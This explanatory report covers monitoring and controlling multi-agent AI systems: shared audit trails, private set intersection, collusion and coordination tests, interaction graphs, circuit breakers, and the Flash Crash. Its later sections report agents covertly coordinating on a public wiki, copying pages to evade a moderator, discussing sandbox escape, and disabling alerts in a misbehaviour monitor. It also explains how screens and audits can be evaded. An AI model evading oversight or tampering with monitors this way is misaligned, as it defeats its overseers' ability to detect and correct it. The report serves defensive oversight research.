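US securities regulators already have a very large shared trace, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which collects order records from brokers and exchanges across the market. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered its creation after the Flash Crash of 2010, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. The SEC has since used CAT data in a prosecution over an alleged $47 million front-running scheme, in which traders profit from advance knowledge of other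 people's orders.

Before the CAT, regulators had to combine several separate trails, which the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes as slow and error-prone work. Investigators can link two sets of records only if both contain the same "key fields" in enough detail, and some records did not. Agents' owners would have the same problem if they each designed their own log and tried to join the logs after an incident. Agreeing on a shared system also took a long time. The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the plan in 2016, and the exchanges reported full implementation in July 2024, 14 years after the crash.

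The CAT has cost far more than the SEC expected. In 2016 the SEC estimated the running costs at $55.8 million a year, but the initial budget for 2025 was over $248 million. The plan anticipated about 14.6 trillion records a year, but by 2024 there were 154 trillion events. That is only about $1.60 per million events, so the high cost comes from the volume. Savings brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million. In March 2026, the SEC (2026) allowed the operators to stop making interim links between the stages of an order unless a regulator asks for them, and to delete data more than three years old. Owners of agents could similarly save money by storing compatible records and joining them only when there is a reason to.

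To protect privacy, the SEC has also removed names, addresses, birth years and social security numbers from the CAT, which identifies customers by anonymised codes. Regulators identify the people behind the codes through other sources, including an older system of requests to brokers. A shared agent trace could copy this arrangement by recording activity in a common database and keeping identities elsewhere until an investigator has grounds to request them.

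On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed taking direct control of the CAT, which is still running, and funding it with money from Congress. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that the SEC considers the system necessary but difficult to administer while 29 exchanges and other self-regulatory bodies own it jointly. The proposal would also apply some clock-synchronisation rules to those bodies for the first time. The public has 60 days from official publication to comment, and current reporting duties continue in the meantime.

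Agents would be harder to cover than share trading. A regulator can compel brokers and exchanges to report because they need a licence, but many owners of agents have no regulator. Share orders also have a standard form, while an agent's message can contain anything. The CAT records orders but not the reasoning of the program that placed them, so even a perfect copy of it for agents would omit their reasoning, which was the most useful field in the four-firm case.

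### Sharing signals without handing over the records

Firms that refuse to join a common database may still agree to compare a few facts, and DNA synthesis shows why this is necessary. Many companies that make DNA to order screen each request for dangerous sequences, but a customer can divide an order among several suppliers so that none of them sees all of it. Suppliers are reluctant to pool their orders because the orders can reveal a customer's unpublished research. Cryptographic screening lets a supplier have an order checked without disclosing its contents, but it does not combine that order with orders placed elsewhere.

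The simplest method is for firms to exchange lists of hashes of suspicious items, such as account numbers, files or planted instructions. Each firm compares the lists it receives with hashes of its own data. This requires few resources and works well against exact copies, but it fails if an attacker changes one character, because the hash changes completely. Exchanging hashes can also reveal more than the firms intend. There are only ten billion ten-digit telephone numbers, so a computer that tests a billion hashes per second can try them all in ten seconds and recover every telephone number on a list.

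Private set intersection prevents this kind of guessing. Suppose A and B want to know which customers they have in common. A converts each customer's identifier x into a number H(x), raises it to a secret power a and sends the result to B. B raises it to its own secret power b and sends it back. They treat B's customers in the same way, in the opposite order. Since

(H(x)^a)^b = (H(x)^b)^a,

a customer on both lists produces the same final number. The firms do this arithmetic in a mathematical system where nobody can feasibly work back to the secret powers. A and B learn which customers they share and how long each other's list is, but nothing about the rest.

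An ordinary computer can compare lists of a million customers in minutes. Getting both firms to write identifiers in the same way is harder, since "Smith Ltd" and "Smith Limited" do not match. A dishonest firm can also find out whether a rival serves particular customers by falsely adding them to its own list.

In the four-firm case, the method would find the customer with four orders if the customer used one identity. It would not find the device by comparing designs, because A holds the shape, B the setting and C the material, and these records have nothing in common. The firms would have to list the job identifiers of all orders with a suspect feature and compare the lists. A job that appears on all three lists deserves attention, but this works only if the firms have kept the same identifier throughout.

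Owners can answer broader questions with secure multi-party computation. Suppose three owners' agents plan to buy 40, 70 and 90 kg of a material tomorrow, and the suppliers have 150 kg. The first owner splits its figure into three random-looking parts, such as 310, −150 and −120. It keeps one part and sends one to each of the other owners, who do the same with their figures. Each owner then adds up the parts it holds and publishes the sum. The three sums add up to 200 kg, which reveals the shortage but not how much each agent plans to buy. Two owners who share their figures can work out the third's by subtraction, so larger groups are safer.

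More complicated calculations are possible, but they are much slower than on open data and need specialised software. The owners must also agree on the question beforehand, so they can check for a known combination of shape, setting and material but cannot browse each other's records for one nobody has thought of.

Swift, the network banks use to send international payment messages, reported in 2025 that it had tested two uses of such methods with 13 banks. Reid and colleagues cite this fraud-detection trial. In the first use, the banks could check information about suspicious accounts with each other in real time. In the second, they jointly trained a fraud-detection model through federated learning, in which each bank trains the model on its own computers and shares the changes to the model instead of the transactions. The joint model found twice as many known frauds as a model trained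 on one bank's data.

The trial used ten million artificial transactions, so performance on real payments could differ. Banks share a strong interest in catching fraud, whereas sellers whose agents keep prices high would not want to be detected. In federated learning, the changes to a model can sometimes reveal parts of the data used to produce them. Joint training also suits harms with many known examples better than new kinds of harm.

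Owners can avoid most of the mathematics by sending their records to a trusted intermediary, such as a marketplace operator, an auditor or a public body, which joins them and reports only what the rules permit. The intermediary can investigate questions that nobody had foreseen, so it has the best chance of finding an unfamiliar combination. The owners must pay for secure storage, skilled staff and independent supervision. The arrangement also creates a single point of failure, since one break-in or one corrupt employee could expose every owner's records.

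### Legal obstacles and owners who stay out

Privacy law applies to many agent records because they contain customers' names, messages and purchases. Replacing names with codes may not change this, because under European data protection law the data remain personal for anyone who can reasonably trace a code back to a person. Owners therefore need a legal basis for sharing records and should share as little as possible. The table of fields allows for this, since most investigations can begin with identifiers, times and hashes while the owners keep the full messages. Partnership on AI's *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026* calls for pilots of agent monitoring that would resolve such questions about data flows.

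Sharing records can also expose trade secrets. B's simulation settings may be worth more to it than the fee for the job, and B could lose legal protection for them by sharing them with someone who has no duty to keep them confidential. Even a list of job identifiers reveals how busy a firm is. The cryptographic methods protect the contents of records better than they protect such patterns of activity.

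Sharing records to expose collusion can make collusion easier, which can raise problems under competition law. If rival sellers saw each other's current prices and plans, they could detect and punish a price cut faster, as the public price feed may have helped German petrol stations to do. Owners should therefore send commercially sensitive records to an intermediary that doesn't compete with them. The intermediary should aggregate or delay what it sends back, except for urgent warnings.

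Owners with something to hide will tend to stay out of voluntary schemes, but even random gaps leave many chains incomplete. If 80% of owners take part, the chance that all four firms in a chain have contributed records is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If the shared rules require both the sender and the recipient to record each handover with the same job identifier, an investigator loses a link only when two neighbouring firms are both absent, and can follow the whole chain about 90% of the time. The absent firms' reasons remain unknown, and the 90% figure is too high if absent firms tend to deal with each other.

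A marketplace can require owners to participate as a condition of access, much as US law requires brokers to report to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). This does not guarantee honest records, because none of the cryptographic methods can detect a false entry that an owner makes about its own agent, although another owner's copy may contradict it.

### What AI developers share with each other

Developers could sometimes join records that owners cannot. If the agents of A and C both run on one developer's servers, that developer handles the text of both, although its contracts and privacy settings may prevent it from keeping or comparing them. A developer has no access to this text when an owner runs an openly available model on the owner's own computers. If A and C use models from different developers, those developers would have to cooperate to join the records.

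The main channel for such cooperation is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also ran their own safety evaluations on each other's models and published the results.

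This helps developers warn each other about a new form of prompt injection or a dangerous ability. The forum's announced categories do not include routine records of what individual customers' agents do, and members keep most of their exchanges confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how much information they share. An owner such as D, which is not a developer, is not a member of the forum.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's September 2026 memo, *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, recommends standard agent identifiers, model registries and an incident reporting system. These would give owners their own channel. For now, if D became suspicious of a job, it would have to contact C directly, even though C's agent might be the compromised one.

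## Detecting coordination and joint effects while systems are running

Finding a joint harm in joined records requires picking out the few jobs, prices or accounts that belong together from among millions of others, usually without knowing in advance what the harm will look like.

### What single-agent monitoring misses

Two agents can jointly produce an outcome that neither one's behaviour hints at. Suppose each agent posts a 0 or a 1 at random, and a machine starts only if the two digits differ, a rule known as exclusive-or. Whichever digit either agent posts, the machine starts half the time. A monitor therefore needs both agents' digits to predict with certainty whether the machine will start, and logs from one agent alone don't improve the prediction, however long they are.

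Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures this as the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Here each digit alone provides 0 bits about whether the machine starts, and the pair provides 1 bit, which is enough to determine it. If three agents post digits and the machine starts when the number of 1s is odd, a monitor that compares every pair of agents still gets 0 bits about whether it starts.

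Real agents rarely behave this neatly, but the four-firm case comes close because the shape, the setting and the material all appear in ordinary jobs.

Correlations too weak to detect between any two agents can also be obvious in the total for many agents. If n agents' daily purchases vary equally and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if the agents were independent. With 1,000 agents and a correlation of 0.01, that is about 11 times. An analyst would need about 40,000 days of records to distinguish that correlation from chance in one pair, but only a few weeks of totals to see that total purchases swing more than three times as widely as they would if the agents were independent. However, paydays, weather and news also make agents buy at the same time, so the analyst could tell from the totals that a shortage could happen,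 but not why.

### Rare harms and false alarms

When harm is rare, even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose one task in 100,000 belongs to a harmful joint project, and a monitor catches 90% of these tasks but also flags 0.1% of ordinary ones. In a million tasks, ten are harmful. The monitor raises about 1,009 alarms, and nine of them (0.9%) are real. If a person needs 15 minutes to check each alarm, checking them all takes about 250 hours.

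A more sensitive monitor would hardly help, because catching all ten harmful tasks would add only one real alarm. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 111,000.

Firms can get closer to that by pooling weak signs. A sign's likelihood ratio is how many times as often it appears in harmful jobs as in ordinary ones, and it changes the odds of harm by simple multiplication:

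odds after the sign = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose one job in 100,000 is harmful and each of the four firms notices a sign with a likelihood ratio of 20. One sign alone raises the probability of harm to about 0.02%, which would not justify refusing a customer. If the four signs are independent, their combined ratio is 20⁴, or 160,000, and the probability rises to about 62%.

Requiring all four signs means missing most of the harmful jobs. If each sign appears independently in 60% of harmful jobs and 3% of ordinary ones, all four would appear together in about 13% of harmful jobs and fewer than one in a million ordinary ones.

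| Rule for raising an alarm | Harmful jobs flagged, out of 10 | Ordinary jobs flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more signs | 8.2 | 5,186 | 0.16% |
| Three or more signs | 4.8 | 106 | 4.3% |
| All four signs | 1.3 | 0.8 | 62% |

An overseer with time for about a hundred checks per million jobs would choose the middle rule.

Correlated signs are much weaker evidence. Suppose that one ordinary job in 1,000 shows all four signs, perhaps because the customer works in an unusual industry or because the four firms bought the same screening software. The four signs together then have a likelihood ratio of only about 130, and the probability of harm is 0.13%. Two independent signs would be stronger evidence, giving a probability of 0.4%. If the four signs always appear together, they are no stronger evidence than one.

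Firms can look for this problem in jobs they already know to be harmless. Among 10,000 such jobs, independent signs would almost never all appear in the same job, whereas a shared cause of this size would make them all appear together in about ten. Independence is harder to check among harmful jobs because there are so few of them.

### Price and bid screens

A price screen is a search for patterns that competing sellers rarely produce. It requires a record of prices and preferably costs. An overseer can run a screen without the sellers' cooperation if prices are public.

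One simple screen divides the standard deviation of a seller's price by its average. If the price averages £10 with a standard deviation of 80p one year, and £12 with a standard deviation of 18p the next, the ratio falls from 8% to 1.5%. Prices that rise and then barely move while costs keep changing deserve a closer look. Another screen compares how quickly sellers match each other's price cuts with how quickly they match price rises. The German petrol stations changed how they matched cuts.

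Both patterns have innocent explanations, such as a long supply contract or an advertised promise to match any lower price. The first screen also misses collusion that includes occasional price wars.

Bid screens apply the same idea to tenders. Suppose a firm wins 40 contracts, and the next-lowest bid is always at least 5% above its own. It could have raised every bid by 4% and still won all 40 contracts. A competing firm would eventually have tried this to increase its profit. The pattern makes more sense if the losers have agreed to bid well above the chosen winner.

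A firm might still have bid low because it feared a close competitor. According to *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024), a test by Chassang and colleagues allows for this by checking whether a firm that was competing could have held any beliefs about its rivals that would explain its bids. Chassang and colleagues have applied the test to real procurement auctions. It requires every firm's bidding history, which a public buyer has but a single supplier doesn't. Conspirators who know about a screen for large gaps can evade it by placing their losing bids closer to the winning one.

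### Testing for regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang propose a test for collusion that needs only one seller's records. A colluding seller passes up short-term profit, and the test measures how much. In the earlier example, colluding earns a seller 15 and undercutting earns it 22. An auditor who kept the rivals' prices as they were and changed only the seller's own would find that it gave up 7 in every period. This lost profit is the seller's regret. A seller that already charges the most profitable price, given its rivals' prices, has no regret.

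The test uses calibrated regret, which treats each price separately. The auditor takes all the periods in which the seller charged a certain price and finds the replacement that would have earned the most in those periods. After doing this for every price the seller used, the auditor adds up the gains and divides by the number of periods, T:

calibrated regret = (1/T) × Σₚ max_q Σ (profit at price q − profit at price p),

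where the inner sum covers the periods in which the seller charged p. If the seller learns to set good prices, its calibrated regret approaches zero over time. If it continues to collude, its regret does not.

Sellers may react to the same information without failing the test. In an example from the paper, hotels in a business district charge more on weekdays because demand is higher. Their prices move together, but none would gain by ignoring the difference in demand between weekdays and weekends.

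The auditor also has to know what the seller would have earned at prices it didn't charge. The pricing program therefore has to vary its prices at random and record the probability of each. If it charges a certain price 5% of the time, the auditor counts each sale at that price 20 times to estimate what would have happened if the seller had always charged it. Hartline and colleagues show that any good pricing program can collect these data with little loss of profit. Because the data come from actual use, a program cannot pass the audit by behaving well only in a laboratory test.

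The regret can be small even when collusion is clear. In another of the paper's examples, two sellers have costs of 0.10 and 0.20, and each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, but the sellers collude at 0.60 and 0.66. On these assumptions, the first seller earns 0.171 per buyer and could have earned 0.177 by charging 0.52. If it charged 0.52 to one buyer in 20 and 0.60 to the others, the auditor would need records of nearly 100,000 buyers to distinguish this difference from chance. A large online shop might collect that many in a few days, while a petrol station with 300 customers a day would need almost 11 months.

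A larger weakness is that the auditor may not know the seller's costs. The test fails a seller only if no plausible cost would explain its prices. In the example, 0.60 would be the first seller's best price if its cost were about 0.26 instead of 0.10, so it could pass by pricing as if its cost were higher. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge this loophole and another, in which a seller ignores information that would have led it to charge less. If a marketplace supplies the pricing program and sellers enter their costs, the marketplace can check prices against those costs, which narrows the first loophole, although sellers could still enter false figures. The model also assumes that a seller's cost stays fixed, so an auditor would have to adapt the model for goods such as petrol, whose costs change.

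The original test works only if the program gives every possible price some chance of being chosen, including absurd ones. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) removes this requirement by measuring pessimistic calibrated regret, the highest regret compatible with the seller's data. A seller can then leave out some prices if its records still rule out a large gain from charging them. If they don't, the missing evidence counts against the seller. No other audit that reliably catches lasting regret can pass more sellers than this one.

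The refinement also strengthens the case for treating each price separately. A simpler but weaker test would compare the seller's profits with those from a single fixed price. Hartline, Wang and Zhang show that a rival can manipulate programs that pass only this test into charging more than the competitive price.

Neither version detects an arrangement that no member would gain by leaving, such as the agents' silence about a job's purpose in the four-firm case.

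### Measuring coordination in a group's actions

Pricing tests need a measure of profit, which many groups of agents don't have. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests for coordination using only a record of what each agent did in each round.

In the main experiments, ten agents running on GPT-4.1 each chose a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate or see each other's choices, and they didn't know how many others there were. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Agents that all make the same choices do badly. If the target is 500 and all ten choose 45, the total is 450. If they all then add 10, the total is 550, and they can go back and forth indefinitely. They succeed only if some change their numbers while others keep theirs the same. In 7,150 preliminary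 runs with 3 to 15 agents, each additional agent reduced the odds of success by about 8%.

Riedl compared three sets of instructions. The first only explained the game, the second added a personality and background for each agent, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

Riedl first recorded whether each agent's number was above or below an equal share of the target, then calculated three scores.

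- The pair score is the information that two agents' current choices give about their next choices only in combination, and that neither agent's choice gives alone.
- The group score is I(group's error now; group's next error) minus the sum of I(each agent's choice now; group's next error). If it is positive, the group's behaviour predicts its own future better than the separate agents can explain.
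- The triplet score is I(three agents' choices now; group's next error) minus the same quantity for the most informative pair among them. If it is positive, the third agent adds something that no pair reveals.

Chance can produce positive scores, so Riedl repeated the calculations on shuffled data. Shuffling which agent made which choice removes any lasting roles. Shifting the agents' records in time relative to each other preserves each agent's habits but removes their alignment in time. If a score is just as high after shuffling, it is not evidence of the kind of coordination that the shuffle removed.

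All three sets of instructions produced some synergy, meaning information that exists only in the combination. With the basic instructions, the group's behaviour over time showed strong synergy, but the agents hardly coordinated. Giving the agents personalities made them consistently different from one another. Only the agents that were also told to consider the others both kept distinct roles and complemented each other in pursuit of the target. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), which reviews the experiment, concludes that performance improves only when a group combines integration with differentiation.

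The method is attractive for oversight mainly because it doesn't require access to agents' messages or reasoning. A marketplace could apply it to orders or prices from agents with different owners. But any monitor that treated synergy as a sign of a plan would have raised a false alarm about the basic groups. The scores don't show whether coordination is harmful, and Riedl claims only that earlier choices predict later results, not that they cause them.

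The calculation also gives inflated scores when records are short. In a game of 15 rounds, three agents acting at random will appear to provide about a third of a bit of information about the group's next result. Riedl's corrections and shuffle tests reduce this problem but don't remove the need for long records. The group score can also be too low, because it subtracts the same information once for every agent that provides it. If the group's error provides 1 bit about its next error and each of ten agents provides the same 0.3 bits, the score is 1 − 3 = −2, which could hide real synergy.

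Larger groups are harder to analyse because the number of triplets rises from 120 with ten agents to more than 166 million with 1,000. Tests of pairs and triplets can also all miss a harm that depends on four agents, as in a four-agent version of the odd-number machine. An overseer who already suspects a particular combination should test that combination directly.

### Graphs of who deals with whom

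An interaction graph shows each agent as a point, with lines between agents that exchange messages, tasks or payments. Tomašev and colleagues propose monitoring these graphs for stable groups of agents that interact heavily with one another, which might form the core of a patchwork AGI.

An operator could measure how closely connected a group of agents is by dividing the number of pairs that deal with each other by the number of possible pairs. Eight agents form 28 possible pairs. If 25 of those pairs deal with each other, the density is 89%, which would be unusually high in a marketplace where two random agents have a 1% chance of doing so. To measure the group's stability across two weeks, the operator could divide the number of agents who were members in both weeks by the number who were members in at least one. If seven of the eight agents return and one new agent joins, the overlap is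 7/9, or 78%.

Because a close and stable group may simply be a good supply chain, Tomašev and colleagues suggest also tracking the most complex tasks that groups complete and how often new collaborations produce new abilities. They recommend watching the trend as well as setting a threshold. An operator could then examine a group whose abilities are growing unusually fast, even if each of its tasks looks harmless.

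The graph would probably not reveal the four firms' device, which might take only three handovers in a chain. Tacit collusion may leave no lines on the graph. Agents that communicate through a shared service can also look unconnected, as they would have in the Hugging Face attack if investigators had drawn only direct messages. The graph should therefore include shared services as points, although popular services will then connect thousands of unrelated agents.

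### Linking identities

To find Sybil identities, or the customer who places four orders, an overseer looks for features that independent parties rarely share, such as payment details, network addresses, times of activity, files and unusual phrases. Each shared feature has a likelihood ratio, like the firms' warning signs, and a rare phrase is stronger evidence than a common one. The overseer links two identities if the combined score of their shared features is high enough, and treats all identities connected through such links as one cluster.

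Comparing every pair of identities can create many false links even when the false-match rate is low. A thousand identities form 499,500 pairs, so a rate of 0.1% would create about 500 false links. Because one link is enough to add an identity to a cluster, false links can pull in many innocent users. At a rate of 0.2%, each identity would have two false links on average, and if these fell at random, about 80% of all identities would end up in one meaningless cluster. Requiring several links to a cluster before adding an identity makes this much less likely.

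Shared infrastructure also makes unrelated agents look alike. Agents that run on the same model may use the same phrases, and agents on the same cloud service may share network addresses. A careful attacker can hide the links between identities by using separate payment accounts and having a model rewrite each message. Clustering therefore works best against people who have not tried to hide these links or who made a mistake. It also shows only that identities probably share a source, not that the source is doing harm.

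### Reading messages and reasoning

Messages can show what agents are trying to do, which prices and graphs rarely can. The reasoning a model writes before it acts is harder to obtain because usually only the owner or developer can store it.

Systems often produce more text than people can read. One person spending 30 seconds on each of the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face attack would need almost 15 working weeks. Random sampling helps if the suspicious topic is common. If 1% of messages mention it, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, but if only one in 10,000 mentions it, the chance is 3%. Searching for known phrases takes less work but misses new wording. AI readers can cover everything, but they make mistakes, and an agent's message might contain an instruction aimed at them.

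Investigators also need to know whether their transcripts are complete. METR noted in an earlier report on the attack that its data had gaps, and OpenAI supplied a more comprehensive set of transcripts in mid-August 2026. An investigator who has only some of the agents' transcripts can think a message is missing when an agent's whole transcript is missing, or overlook the agent that started a plan.

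Written reasoning was useful in that investigation, but it may become less so. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI's evaluations of GPT-6 Astra showed a substantial decline in how much the model's reasoning can reveal about possible misbehaviour. Agents can also hide communication in ordinary-looking text or actions, so a log with no signs of coordination does not prove that they didn't coordinate.

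Agents may also interfere with the monitor. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened a system that flags misbehaviour and turned off some of its alerts. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* that the company did not yet have a satisfying explanation. Monitored agents should therefore not have permission to change the monitor, and an overseer should treat a sudden drop in alerts as a warning.

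### How outsiders found a message board for agents

Outsiders can sometimes detect coordination without access to a developer's records. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Byrd and colleagues, September 2026) describes how agents exchanged answers and advice on DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki about programming.

After the Hugging Face attack, researchers wondered whether agents had left other traces on the internet, according to *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026). They asked Kimi K3, an AI model, what kinds of website an agent might be able to write to, and used a script to search each kind, including old wikis. The researchers therefore started from a guess about where agents could communicate, rather than from a suspicious message or a complaint.

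The agents began posting on DseWiki on 24 May. A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and removed them as spam. From 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, and some made backup copies when they detected that the moderator was deleting pages. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July. The researchers found the posts only in late August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*.

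A simple count of edits would have raised an alarm in June, because an almost unused site was suddenly receiving about 77 an hour. The moderator noticed something wrong but had no reason to connect it with agents elsewhere and no obvious place to report it. Regularly looking for agents in unusual places would have helped more than better statistics.

The researchers combined several clues to establish who was running the agents. About half of the account names referred to OpenAI, and much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses. These two clues are weak because anyone can choose a name that mentions OpenAI, and many companies use Microsoft's servers. TechSpot adds that the logs included page requests from ChatGPT and visits from OpenAI's network addresses. The visits are stronger evidence because the agents stopped abruptly after them. OpenAI later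 confirmed the incident.

Public posts also left it unclear how many agents were involved and what they were doing. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) counts 18,000 messages under 3,700 names, but one agent can use several names. Ars Technica thought OpenAI was probably testing the agents' hacking abilities, whereas Willison describes a web research benchmark. Investigators with access to OpenAI's records could settle both questions quickly.

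Within hours of the data's publication, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, had given it to his own agent and told it to search for the same odd names and repeated phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that he and other volunteers say they have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of the sites contain only a handful of posts, and much of the activity has not been independently confirmed. This kind of search is more likely to find agents that resemble those already known, and anyone who has read the published data can imitate their style.

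The DseWiki agents came from one developer and wrote on a public page, so they were easier to find than agents with different owners that use private channels. Even so, the volunteers have not been able to connect most of the newer sites to any company. They can read what the agents wrote, but only the operators' records would show who was running them.

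## Stopping a joint harm and establishing what caused it

An overseer who detects a possible joint harm usually has to act before anyone knows what is causing it. The main interventions, from mildest to strongest, are limiting how fast agents can act, delaying their actions, revoking their credentials, quarantining a single agent and halting the whole platform. A circuit breaker is a rule that applies one of these automatically when measured activity passes a limit. The agents must not be able to change it, just as they must not be able to change a monitor.

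### Five ways to intervene

As Reid and colleagues emphasise, the level of shared governance determines who can use each control.

| Measure | Single governance | Federated governance | Open governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | The owner limits every agent | The operator limits traffic on its platform | Each service limits its own visitors |
| Delay | The owner can hold back any action | The operator can hold back orders and payments that pass through it | Each firm can delay only its own side of a deal |
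| Revoked credentials | The owner withdraws all access | The operator withdraws access to the platform | An owner can revoke its own agent's tokens, but other firms have to check them |
| Quarantine | The owner isolates the agent | The operator cuts the agent off from the platform, but it may keep running elsewhere | Each firm can block the agent only for itself |
| Full halt | The owner stops everything | The operator stops the platform, but not the agents | Nobody can |

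A rate limit gives people time to investigate with little disruption. Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 kg of a material and normally sells 50 kg an hour. If purchasing agents suddenly order 1,000 kg an hour, the stock will run out in an hour. Limiting total sales to 200 kg an hour would give the marketplace five hours to find out why orders rose. If the alarm is false, some honest buyers will have to wait. A limit per agent would not stop a thousand agents from each placing a small order, and one party could get round it with Sybil identities. A limit on total sales lets one buyer use up the quota early and shut out its competitors. A patient attacker can stay just below either limit.

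Delays suit actions that nobody can undo, such as the first cut in firm D's workshop. A delay of ten minutes on each of 50,000 jobs a year would make customers wait more than 8,000 hours in total, so it makes sense to delay only the riskier jobs. The delay also has to be longer than the wait for review. If a reviewer needs 15 minutes per job, an attacker who submits 40 suspicious but harmless jobs can keep the reviewer busy for ten hours while the harmful one takes effect unexamined. If jobs instead wait until somebody approves them, the attacker can hold up everyone's work.

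A delay on price changes can also weaken tacit collusion, because it gives a seller that undercuts its rivals more time to profit before they can respond. But if the rivals can see the pending price, they can prepare a matching cut, and the advantage disappears.

Revoking an agent's credentials prevents it from taking on new work, at least with partners who check them, but not from finishing what it has started, so D's machine would keep cutting. A mistaken revocation interrupts all the agent's jobs, including those with partners who have no complaint. Competitors could exploit this by posting planted instructions in the agent's name, so an operator should check who signed a message before acting on it. A guilty owner can return under a new identity if identities are easy to obtain.

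Quarantine cuts an agent off from the others but preserves its memory and logs for investigators. It delays everyone who is waiting for the agent's work, and achieves little if other agents can take over its part in the harm. If each copy of a planted instruction leads to two more, an operator has to quarantine more than half of the agents that would pass it on for the spread to die out. An attacker can also let the operator catch one expendable agent while the others continue.

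When nobody knows which agents are involved, a full halt may be the only measure that works, but it also stops harmless work. Someone who would profit from an interruption, such as an owner who wants to escape a bad contract, could trigger a halt deliberately. Agents that expect a halt may also rush to act before it starts, which makes the halt more likely.

An overseer can compare these costs with the harm that a measure would prevent. If the measure costs C, would prevent harm worth H, and the probability that the harm is real is p, it is worth using when

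p > C / H.

Suppose the harm would cost £10 million, a quarantine costs £2,000 and a halt costs £200,000. The quarantine is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 0.02%, and the halt if it is above 2%. In the earlier example of four firms that pool their warning signs, alarms that required two signs were real 0.16% of the time, which would justify a quarantine but not a halt. Alarms that required three signs were real 4.3% of the time, which would justify either. If the marketplace handled 50,000 jobs a year and halted whenever there were three signs, it would halt five or six times a year, nearly always because of a false alarm. The halts would still save more than they cost over time, but customers might leave before they saw the benefit.

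### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash is probably the best-documented case in which automated systems with different owners caused harm together, though the systems were trading programs, not agents built on language models. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and shares respectively. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version of its summary.

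Share prices were already falling that day because of the European debt crisis. The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. By 2:30 pm, the value of waiting orders to buy E-Minis had dropped from almost $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The program sold all the contracts in 20 minutes, though the company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell that many.

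High-frequency trading firms, which trade very rapidly and hold only small positions, probably bought many of the first contracts. At 2:41 they began reselling them, increasingly to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, the high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Outstanding buy orders fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

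At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause gave buyers time to return. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause. It continued unchanged afterward, selling the remaining 40,000 by about 2:51 while prices rose.

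By then the crisis had spread to individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after a sudden fall, and these pauses began at about the same time. Each firm was sensibly protecting itself, but together they removed many of the buyers. Some sell orders were then matched with stub quotes, which are placeholder prices that dealers post far from the market because they must always quote a price. Some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. The market-wide circuit breakers never triggered. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's regulator agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

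### The safeguards that followed

The SEC first addressed the shares that had lost their buyers. From June 2010, all US exchanges paused trading in any S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes. In September the SEC extended this pilot rule to about a thousand large companies and some funds. It also approved clearer rules on which trades the exchanges would cancel, because fear of cancellation had made some traders reluctant to buy. CME Group had called for uniform cancellation rules and an end to stub quotes, which the SEC banned later that year.

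In 2013 the exchanges began to replace the pauses for single shares with price bands. A share cannot trade outside its band, and trading pauses only if the price stays at the edge. Regulators also lowered the first trigger for a market-wide halt to a 7% fall in the S&P 500.

These safeguards have a mixed record. On 24 August 2015, the price bands set off nearly 1,300 pauses in about 470 shares and funds. Some funds traded far below the value of the shares they held, and the pauses made it harder for traders to work out what the funds were worth. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes on four days. On three of those days, the market still closed more than 7% down. The halts worked as designed, but nobody can observe how far prices would have fallen without them.

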